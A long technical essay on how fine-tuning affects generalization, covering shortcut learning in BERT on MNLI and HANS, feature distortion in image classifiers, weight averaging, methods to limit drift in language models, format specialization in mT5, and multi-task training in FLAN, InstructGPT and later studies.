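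On MNLI's development set, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93% of the labels on average. But on HANS's swapped sentences, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. The original 0% was therefore unluckily low, though even the average is far below chance.

This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many low points about equally good on MNLI, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the copies by whether they followed the word-overlap rule gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by which low-loss region they reached.

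Fine-tuning a model several times and keeping the copy with the best held-out score would give almost no protection against this. Picking the copy that generalized best would not fully solve the problem either, because none of the 100 scored above 14% where the subsequence rule was wrong, or above 24% where the constituent rule was wrong.

Longer training may help, so fitting the training data more closely may not always make a model narrower. The experiments above went through the training set three times. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that more than ten passes significantly improved BERT's results on HANS.

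### Prompting a large model, fine-tuning a small one

If fine-tuning teaches shortcuts, few-shot prompting might avoid them. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) compared a later version of GPT-3, given 16 examples in its prompt, with fine-tuned versions of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Besides MNLI and HANS, they used QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and PAWS, a harder set where shared words are a poor guide to the answer.

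| Model | MNLI | HANS | Drop | QQP | PAWS | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 91.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |

GPT-3's accuracy fell much less on both harder tests. It was also far more accurate than the other two on PAWS. But RoBERTa still had the highest score on HANS, and GPT-3's drop there was small partly because it started from a lower score.

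The comparison can't show that prompting was the reason, because the models also differed in size and pretraining. The original GPT-3 was roughly 500 times as large as BERT and RoBERTa, which had about 350 million weights each. Isolating the effect of the method requires prompting and fine-tuning the same model.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Both methods used 16 examples, and the test was the word-overlap part of HANS. With examples from MNLI, fine-tuning beat prompting by about 9 percentage points for the model with 6.7 billion weights and 8 points for the one with 13 billion. At 30 billion, the two methods were level. The smallest models did badly on HANS with either method.

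This is strong evidence that size explains much of GPT-3's apparent advantage. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on a whole dataset, because Mosbach and colleagues used at most 128 examples. Within that range, more examples made the larger models better on HANS, while the smallest improved only on the original task. They also found that 50 examples from HANS were enough to distinguish good from bad versions of a model saved during training.

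### Shortcuts in newer models

A larger model can still learn the word-overlap rule if its training data favors the rule strongly enough. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on artificial MNLI-style examples. In one version, every entailment example followed the rule and no other example did. Accuracy on the HANS examples that break the rule fell towards zero. Artificial data that they hadn't selected in this way didn't consistently cause this drop.

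Models that write whole answers are harder to predict. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained three Llama 3 models on mathematics, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. They planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data, such as an irrelevant word that appeared in every correct solution. They compared SFT with DPO and KTO, two methods that also learn from answers marked as bad.

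With the irrelevant word in the mathematics data, average accuracy barely changed for any of the three methods; SFT's was 55% at the lower level and 57% at the higher one. When the correct answers to document questions came only from the later part of the passage, SFT fell from 44% to 32%, while DPO stayed at about 30%. SFT's largest fall, from 47% to 11%, came when the planted examples all gave "no answer" as the correct response, which is close to teaching the model a different task.

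An irrelevant word probably does less harm in a written solution than in a one-word classification. The SFT loss covers every token of the solution, so the model still has to predict the arithmetic, whereas on MNLI it predicts only the label. The smaller differences may also be noise, because the study has only one run for each combination of model, dataset, method and level (162 in total), and the hundred BERTs show how misleading a single run can be.

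Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, give a cleaner example of two rules that fit the same data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples with inputs $y-2$ and $y+2$ and answer $y$. "Add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" both fit every example. For a new pair such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On such pairs, the model's answers matched the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%.

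Gao and colleagues also trained the model to choose between five diagnoses. Some patient descriptions included an early suggestion from someone else, which was right in 70% of those training cases. At test time, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 66% to 37%. To fix this, they stated in words which evidence the model should use and built that statement into the loss. This almost completely solved the sums but only raised accuracy on the medical cases with wrong suggestions to 45%.

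Models can still rely on shortcuts without fine-tuning. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested whether models could answer MNLI questions with the nouns removed. The models kept much more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI, another inference benchmark. To rule out memorisation of published questions as the explanation, the researchers wrote 368 new ones, some in MNLI's style and some without the cues that give away its answers. All eight large language models showed the same shortcut pattern on the new questions.

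So a good score on held-out examples from the same source is still weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. Adding counterexamples can help, but only if someone knows which shortcut to look for. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated part of that search. A language model proposes suspicious patterns, and a program keeps those linked to a label. Another model then edits each pattern out without changing the meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, so a pattern in the training data doesn't always become a shortcut in the model.

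## Image classifiers that lose accuracy on new kinds of image

BERT learned a shortcut that fitted nearly all of its training data. But fine-tuning can make a model less robust even when the data contains no obvious shortcut and pretraining has given the model good features for the task. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in image classifiers on ten test sets and explained it with a model simple enough to analyze mathematically.

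### Training the whole network or only the last layer

An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Its last layer, called the head, combines the features into a score for each label. The score for an image $x$ is $v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B(x)$ is the list of features computed by a network with weights $B$, and $v$ is the head's weights.

To adapt a pretrained network to new labels, a developer usually adds a new final layer, called the head, whose weights start random or at zero. Full fine-tuning trains the head together with the pretrained layers that produce the features. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the features unchanged.

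Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on networks pretrained in several ways, including CLIP, which learned to match images from the web with their captions. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others that had the same labels but different images. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the new images.

| Training images | New images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
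| DomainNet: sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Living-17: some types of an animal, such as black bears | Other types, such as polar bears | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30: some members of groups such as fruit | Other members of the same groups | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| FMoW: satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
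| CIFAR-10: ten categories of animals and vehicles | STL, a separate collection | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet: a thousand categories | ImageNetV2, a close imitation | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R: paintings, sculptures and so on | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch: sketches | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A: photographs that an older network got wrong | 27.8 | 45.7 |
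| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Full fine-tuning was more accurate on held-out images from the training sources, averaging 85.1% compared with 82.9% for probing. On the new images, probing was more accurate by about seven percentage points. It was less accurate than fine-tuning only on the two sets of new images that researchers had built to resemble the training data as closely as possible.

DomainNet accounts for a good part of the gap. Full fine-tuning did worse than probing there even on held-out sketches, so this result isn't really a trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar images. It may have done worse because there were only about 20,000 training images. Without DomainNet, the average gap on new images shrinks to five points, but probing is still more accurate on seven of the nine remaining sets.

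### How training distorts the features

To explain the result, Kumar and colleagues studied a network with two layers, no non-linear steps and a squared loss. A version with only three weights shows the mechanism. The model predicts

$$\hat{y} = v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

and the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has found perfect features, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the new head starts at $v = 0.5$. In every training input, $x_2 = 0$. One could think of $x_1$ as the evidence in photographs and $x_2$ as evidence that appears only in drawings, with a training set made up entirely of photographs.

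On the training input $(1, 0)$, the model predicts $vb_1$, so the loss is $(vb_1 - 1)^2$. Its slopes with respect to the three weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2(vb_1-1)b_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_1} = 2(vb_1-1)v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_2} = 0$$

Full fine-tuning therefore raises $v$ and $b_1$ but doesn't change $b_2$, because $b_2$ doesn't affect any training prediction. With very small steps, $v$ changes in proportion to $b_1$ and $b_1$ in proportion to $v$, which keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant at $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, at which point $v \approx 0.83$ and $b_1 \approx 1.20$.

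The model is now exact on every training input, but on the input $(0, 1)$ it predicts $vb_2 = 0.83$ instead of 1. The head stopped short of the correct value because $b_1$ had grown to make up the difference, while $b_2$ had not grown. Training changes the features only in directions that occur in the training inputs, but the head applies to every input. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

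Linear probing keeps $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and trains only the head, which ends at $v = 1$. The model is then correct on every input.

The size of the error depends on where the head starts. From $v = 0$, another common choice, full fine-tuning ends up 21% too low on $(0, 1)$, and from $v = 2$ it ends up 82% too high. Stopping early doesn't help. When $v$ starts at 0.5, it climbs steadily towards 0.83, so the model is even further off on $(0, 1)$ at every earlier moment. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that the error on new inputs stays above a fixed level throughout training if the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts far enough from the right one. They also tested real networks, choosing the stopping point and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the best accuracy on the new images themselves. The accuracy of full fine-tuning rose to 61.3%,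 still well below the 67.1% for probing.

With imperfect features, full fine-tuning can instead do better than probing. If pretraining had left $b_2$ at 1.2, probing would be 20% too high on $(0, 1)$, while full fine-tuning would be almost exactly right by luck. Kumar and colleagues think errors are very unlikely to cancel like this in practice. Full fine-tuning also has a more dependable advantage when features are poor, because it can improve them, whereas probing can only change how the head combines them. On Living-17, an older pretrained network with worse features reached 71% accuracy on new animals with full fine-tuning and 66% with probing.

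### Training the head first

The analysis suggests training the head alone first, then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the example, training the head brings $v$ to 1 and the loss to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are never perfect, so fine-tuning can still improve them, but it no longer has to correct a badly wrong head at the same time.

In the experiments, this two-stage method averaged 85.7% accuracy on held-out images and 68.9% on new kinds of image, better on both than probing or full fine-tuning alone. It took about as much computing as full fine-tuning, since probing adds little.

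Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved on Living-17. Under full fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar types of animal and 0.0167 for new ones. When the head was trained first, the distances were only 0.0011 and 0.0009. This difference between the two methods strongly supports the explanation. The difference between familiar and new animals supports it only weakly, because the simple theory predicts that features for inputs unlike the training data won't move at all, and the features for new animals moved almost as much as those for familiar ones. Pictures of black bears and polar bears have a lot in common, so changes made for one also affect the other.

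### Averaging the old and new weights

CLIP can classify images without any task-specific training. Given a list of labels, it checks which caption, such as "a photo of a lemon," fits the picture best. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used this ability to combine the model before fine-tuning with the model after it. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

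$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The result is a single network that takes no more computation to run than the original. They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the images the network will be used on. The table gives their results for a large CLIP model on ImageNet and on five sets of shifted images, four of which Kumar and colleagues also used.

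| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the head trained | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of old and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 |

This is stronger evidence of harm than the comparison with probing, because here fine-tuning made the model worse on shifted images than it was before. But the averaged model beat the two models it was made from on both measures.

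Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights generally produces a network that does no better than chance, so it is surprising that averaging the old and new CLIP weights works. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the line between the two sets of weights, but they did not settle why. Part of the benefit seems to come from the two models making different mistakes. In tests where they trained only the head, the old model was more confident on shifted images and the new one on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the combined prediction where it was more reliable.

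The method works only if the old model can already do the task to some extent. In the three-weight example, the old model has an untrained head, and averaging would give predictions 27% too low on the training input and 33% too low on $(0, 1)$.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that ordinary test scores were a poor guide to robustness, as with the hundred copies of BERT. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates scored only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as eight points apart on shifted images.

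### What the linear theory leaves out

Kumar and colleagues' theory leaves out non-linear steps, which real networks depend on. They also suggest that later work study different learning rates for different layers and explicit penalties for moving away from the old weights.

The CLIP results suggest that a poor starting head, which is the cause given in the theory, can't be the whole explanation for the damage. Wortsman and colleagues began full fine-tuning with the head that CLIP derives from captions, which was already good, and the model still lost nearly five points on shifted images. Keeping a model close to its pretrained state doesn't fully solve the problem. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found that methods that preserve the pretrained weights, features or outputs don't improve robustness on every version of CLIP.

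The theory fits BERT better than it fits today's language models. BERT received a new classifier for each task, whereas a model like GPT-3 keeps its output layer from pretraining. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a different order of events in models that keep their output layer. They pretrained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could take several forms, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of these forms. The networks soon stopped producing the missing forms, but still treated them as equivalent to the others when they appeared earlier in a sequence. This ability faded only after many times more training.

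Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change in internal features to random noise that builds up over many training steps. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time until the networks stopped producing the missing forms, but roughly quadrupled the time until the internal features changed. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this later change. They saw the same two stages in a model pretrained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one. So a language model that does badly after a short fine-tuning run may still have the relevant features.

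### Limiting drift in language models

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to limit how much SFT changes a language model. They mostly measure retention, so their results don't directly test robustness. RL also tends to limit forgetting, but these methods use only SFT.

Averaging the old and new weights, the remedy used for image classifiers, doesn't always work for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented writers. On Qwen3-4B, plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised accuracy on those facts from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered scores on four general tests by an average of 9.6 points. Weight averaging reached 82.5% on the facts, with a larger average drop of 15.7 points on the general tests. It also did worse than plain SFT on a Llama model. The researchers chose each method's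 settings by its score on the new facts, which may have favored very aggressive training before the averaging. Their own method, which takes smaller steps when the training loss is high, reached 83.3% with no drop on the general tests.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on more than how much the model changes. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to translate and measured drift by how far its output probabilities on general text moved from the original model's. LoRA and a method that trained only the bottom four and top eight layers produced almost the same drift. LoRA cut the general score from 42.2 to 34.5 and made the translations worse, while training the selected layers left the score at 42.3 and improved the translations. Training only the bottom 16 layers caused similar drift and gave the worst translations of all.

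Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, replace one large change with a series of smaller ones. Their method, Anchored Learning, first produces an ordinary SFT model and freezes it. It then returns to the original model and trains that towards a target between its current behavior and the frozen model's. After each round, it computes a new target from wherever the model has got to:

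$$q_t(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p_t$ is the current model's probability for the next token $y$ and $q_t$ is the target. With $\alpha = 0.5$, if the current model gives a token 1% and the SFT model gives it 81%, the target is 9% before rescaling to make all the probabilities sum to one. If that token were the one in the training answer, plain SFT would immediately push its probability towards 100%.

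They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with three training tasks: school mathematics (iGSM), medical calculations (MedCalc) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Each table cell shows the score on the trained task, then the average score on six general tests, both in percent.

| Method | iGSM / general | MedCalc / general | IFEval / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 / 57.1 | 13.3 / 57.1 | 39.8 / 57.1 |
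| Plain SFT | 100.0 / 1.7 | 57.4 / 2.6 | 69.4 / 51.6 |
| SFT with a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 / 49.6 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 44.9 / 55.4 |
| SFT with a penalty for drift | 60.6 / 11.9 | 35.6 / 9.2 | 50.4 / 52.2 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 25.0 / 57.1 | 21.6 / 52.7 | 52.6 / 54.3 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 / 53.3 | 56.3 / 51.1 | 65.2 / 54.2 |

Plain SFT on mathematics or medical calculations reduced the general scores almost to zero, but lowering the learning rate prevented most of the damage. Anchored Learning added a smaller improvement. On iGSM, its general average was 3.7 points higher than with the lower learning rate, and about four-fifths of that difference came from a single test, Countdown, which requires the model to combine given numbers to reach a target. The two methods scored practically the same on the four programming tests, two of which are stricter versions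 of the other two.

In one Countdown question, the task was to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77. The model trained at the lower learning rate set up variables in the style of its iGSM exercises and answered (55 + 56) × 77, which is 8,547. The model trained with Anchored Learning found a correct solution, 77 + 56 − 55.

The method mathematically guarantees less than its name may suggest, because it limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. If every round matched its target exactly, the original model's weight in the mixture would halve each round and fall to about 3% after the five rounds that Wang and colleagues used. The final model would then behave almost exactly like the plain SFT model on the training inputs. The abilities it keeps must come either from rounds that stopped short of their targets or from different behavior on inputs outside the training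 set. The training examples leave that behavior undetermined, just as they did for $(0, 1)$.

The trade-off remained in a larger model with 7 billion weights, whose general average fell from 67.4% to 61.6% under Anchored Learning and to 59.2% at the lower learning rate. Anchored Learning takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much computing as plain SFT. It helped most when Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight model on the three tasks one after another. At the end, the model trained with Anchored Learning still scored 70% on iGSM, compared with 33% at the lower learning rate, although the general averages were almost equal.

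A company that can afford to run two models could instead keep the original unchanged. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the original model receives the fine-tuned model's answer before writing its own. On average across 19 pairs of models, the combination stayed within 2.2 points of the original on general abilities. It also solved some problems that neither model could solve alone.

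## Training on one task compared with training on many: mT5 and FLAN

The methods above change only the training procedure, but the choice of data can matter just as much. In two sets of experiments at Google, one model could do almost nothing else after it was fine-tuned on a single task. Another model was fine-tuned on dozens of tasks and got better at tasks it had not been trained on.

### A model that answered "True" or "False" to everything

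In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual relative of T5 with 13 billion weights. They trained it on RTE, a SuperGLUE task in which the model answers "True" or "False" to whether one text implies another. They then tested it on other tasks, with one worked example of the task in each prompt. The last column of the table shows their remedy, ProMoT.

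| Task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the trained task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (does a text support a claim?) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Web Questions (general knowledge) | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
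| WikiLingua (summaries) | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Average of the untrained tasks | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |

(The translation score, BLEU, and the summary score measure overlap with a reference text. The others are percentages of correct answers. The average also includes English to Romanian.)

Scores on six of the eight untrained tasks dropped to practically zero. The average fell by only two points because the score on CB, whose answers look like RTE's, rose by 27 points (15 more right answers on a 56-question test). The model lost most of its other abilities but improved on a task closely related to the trained one, so this was a failure of retention, not robustness.

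Wang and colleagues found that after 300 training steps, or about eight passes through RTE's 2,490 examples, the model answered 90% of TriviaQA questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those answers to more than 99% of requests to translate into German. They call this format specialization, meaning that the model learns the answer format of the task it is trained on and uses it for other tasks too.

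The SFT loss is one reason to expect this early in training. Suppose the model starts by giving "True" and "False" a probability of 1% each, so its loss is about 4.6. If it learns only that the answer is always one of the two, and gives each 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. That is 85% of the possible improvement, and the model hasn't yet learned anything about which texts imply which. Every training example also pushes the model towards the format, while the pushes towards "True" and towards "False" partly cancel out.

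To test this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels, which left only the format to learn. At the start of training, the shuffled labels pushed the weights in almost the same direction as the correct ones (a cosine similarity close to 1). By step 400, the similarity had fallen to around 0.2.

### Learning the format in a removable prompt

ProMoT splits training into two stages. The first freezes the model and trains a "soft prompt", a list of 100 vectors that go before the input like words but don't have to match real ones. The second keeps the soft prompt in place, frozen, and trains the model. Because the prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", the second stage should do little to train that format into the weights. For a task with a different format, the user removes the prompt.

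As the table shows, this kept nearly all of the other abilities without lowering the RTE score. Training the prompt and the model at the same time didn't work, because the TriviaQA score fell to 0.8%. The result shows that a model can learn RTE without losing its general knowledge. That knowledge may also have survived in the ordinary fine-tuned model, though this result doesn't show it. The small networks of Luo and colleagues make it plausible, since they stopped producing certain symbols long before they stopped recognizing them.

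Format specialization can also hide skills that transfer to other tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on English-to-French translation, the model tended to write French when the prompt asked for German, and its German score fell from 4.0 to 0.7. With ProMoT, the German score rose to 15.5, and the Romanian score rose from 1.8 to 18.5. ProMoT only partly prevented the loss on PaLM 8B, another Google model. That model's average score on the untrained tasks fell from 26.1 to 17.8 with ordinary fine-tuning on French and to 22.4 with ProMoT.

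Adding a second task to the training data also made a large difference. TriviaQA accuracy was 0.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on RTE and 0.03% after French translation, but 15.8% after training on a mixture of the two, close to the original 17.6%, even though neither task involves trivia. A likely explanation is that a model trained on two formats has to use the prompt to determine which one applies. But the German score was still only 0.9 and the XSum score 0.4, so two tasks were far from enough to keep the model general.

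### FLAN and the held-out groups

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 groups by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that state the task as an instruction, for example "Please translate this sentence to French". They fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion weights on a mixture of the datasets in this form and called the result FLAN. This method is known as instruction tuning.

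The FLAN paper tested transfer fairly strictly. To test the model on one group of tasks, it used a version trained without any dataset from that group. It also left out groups that were too similar, so the version tested on natural language inference had not been trained on paraphrase detection either.

With no examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It still won on 10 when only GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use whichever template did best on separate development questions. GPT-3 was pretrained differently, so comparing FLAN with its own base model is a better way to judge the effect of fine-tuning. The table gives some of the results, with FLAN's scores averaged over templates.

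| Task | Base model | FLAN | GPT-3 | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, third round (inference) | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| CB (inference) | 42.9 | 64.1 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 | 40.6 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 25.4 | 24.6 | 29.7 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 |

For translation, instruction tuning mostly replaced the examples in the prompt, which suggests that FLAN learned to recognize a request for a translation more than it learned to translate better. Without examples, the base model averaged 10.0 over the six language directions and FLAN averaged 31.0. With five examples in its prompt, the base model reached 31.7, while FLAN with examples reached only 33.0. For inference, instruction tuning improved scores where examples did not. On the first round of ANLI, FLAN without examples scored 47.7, while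 the base model scored about 39 with or without them.

Instruction tuning made FLAN better than its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what pronouns refer to. Most of these tests involve completing a sentence. Wei and colleagues point out that the base model already completes text, so an instruction adds little.

### How many tasks, and how large a model?

Wei and colleagues then held out three groups (inference, common sense and general-knowledge questions) and trained on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out groups rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. They added the groups with the most datasets first, so the experiment can't show which groups helped most.

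Using four datasets from each group instead of one raised the held-out average by almost 10%, but using ten templates for each dataset instead of one made hardly any difference. By contrast, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found a large benefit from varied prompts within a single task, as the next section describes. Removing the instructions from FLAN's training data, leaving only inputs and outputs, lowered the average over four held-out groups from 55.2 to 37.3.

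Instruction tuning helped the models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at the held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that about 40 training tasks used up the small models' whole capacity, but they didn't test this explanation. Later experiments improved models of 8 billion and even 1.5 billion weights by training them on many tasks, so such training doesn't always harm small models.

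### InstructGPT's alignment tax

A model fine-tuned on broad data can still lose some of its earlier abilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts with good answers, then trained with RL to write answers that people preferred. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and covered many tasks, including writing stories and summaries. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

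But RL also lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", because the model became more useful to customers at the expense of other abilities. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining text into the RL stage, so that training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

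Here $r$ is a second model's estimate of how much people would like answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\beta$ term is the usual drift penalty, measured from the SFT model, and the $\gamma$ term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text $z$ well.

The added text reduced the losses on all of these tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed somewhat below GPT-3's. People liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty preserved the old abilities less well than adding text did. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it made the answers much worse as scored by $r$.

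### Newer tests of variety

*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more current training methods than those used for FLAN and InstructGPT. It used SFT to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to work with software tools. One set of runs spread 12,000 examples over one to four fields (finance, medicine, biology and academic research). Another set used 12,000 to 48,000 examples of web research, all with the same two tools. All runs had the same number of training steps, so those with larger datasets repeated examples less but did not train for longer.

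| Training data | GAIA (web research) | Finance Agent | MedAgentBench (patient records) | SWE-bench (fixing software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 2.0 | 38.4 | 10.8 |
| 12,000 examples, finance only | 32.0 | 14.0 | 38.8 | 10.9 |
| 12,000 examples, four fields | 50.5 | 18.0 | 47.6 | 12.5 |
| 12,000 examples, web research only | 38.1 | 5.5 | 22.9 | 4.4 |
| 48,000 examples, web research only | 47.8 | 4.7 | 29.7 | 4.2 |

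This single study shows the same pattern as the Google experiments. Narrow training on web research made the model worse at patient records and software, and four times as much of that training didn't reverse the losses. Broad training improved all four scores. Other things matter besides the number of fields, though. With 12,000 examples from academic research alone, the model scored 14.2 on SWE-bench, higher than with four fields.

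In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test for RL. They wrote 400 small programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 other kinds. All four models did better when trained on more kinds. Since a single program can generate unlimited problems, the models trained on fewer kinds weren't short of data.

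Zeng and colleagues also took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving on its original mixture of mathematics, programming and other problems. Training it on all 400 kinds raised its average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.4 points. Continuing with the original mixture added 0.5 points, despite using three times as much computing.

The benefit of further variety can be small, however. In *Forge* (2026), RL on ten tasks scored 53.6 on out-of-distribution tests, compared with 53.0 for three tasks and the same total amount of data. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use tools in 50, 75 and 85 simulated environments. Scores rose each time, but the second step helped less than the first, perhaps because the last ten environments overlapped with earlier ones. (It was also a smaller step.)

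### Are the new tasks really new?

One could object that training on many tasks only makes more tasks familiar, without making a model general. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that developers train and test today's AI agents in a narrow set of fixed environments, and that the agents' performance often collapses when the rules change.

InstructGPT provides some evidence for the objection. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's datasets. When people compared the two models' answers to customers' requests, they preferred InstructGPT's 78% of the time. The FLAN version also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the 13,000 prompts with good answers. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended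 writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. FLAN's dozens of tasks, though varied by the standards of language research, were narrow compared with what customers asked for.

Experiments with robots show a similar pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on one object in eight scenes with training on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes worked better by 6.6 percentage points in unseen scenes, while varying the objects worked better by 9.4 points on unseen objects.

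But familiarity can't explain all of the improvement. FLAN improved at inference without training on inference or paraphrases, and the models in *RLVE* improved at kinds of problem that none of their training programs could generate. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) shows how this could happen. It studied small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as fitting a line to data. Networks trained on too little variety behaved as if only their training tasks existed, but with enough variety they switched to a general solution that also worked on new tasks of the same type. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models already trained on much of the web.

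Many-task training seems to teach whatever the tasks have in common. For FLAN, that was following a written instruction, which helps with a wide range of new tasks but not with completing a sentence. The results in *DIVE* suggest that the benefit shrinks as tasks become less like the training data. Training on four fields raised the GAIA score by 28 points, but Chen and colleagues had included GAIA questions among the patterns for their training tasks. On SWE-bench, where the kind of task and the tools are different, the gain was under two points.

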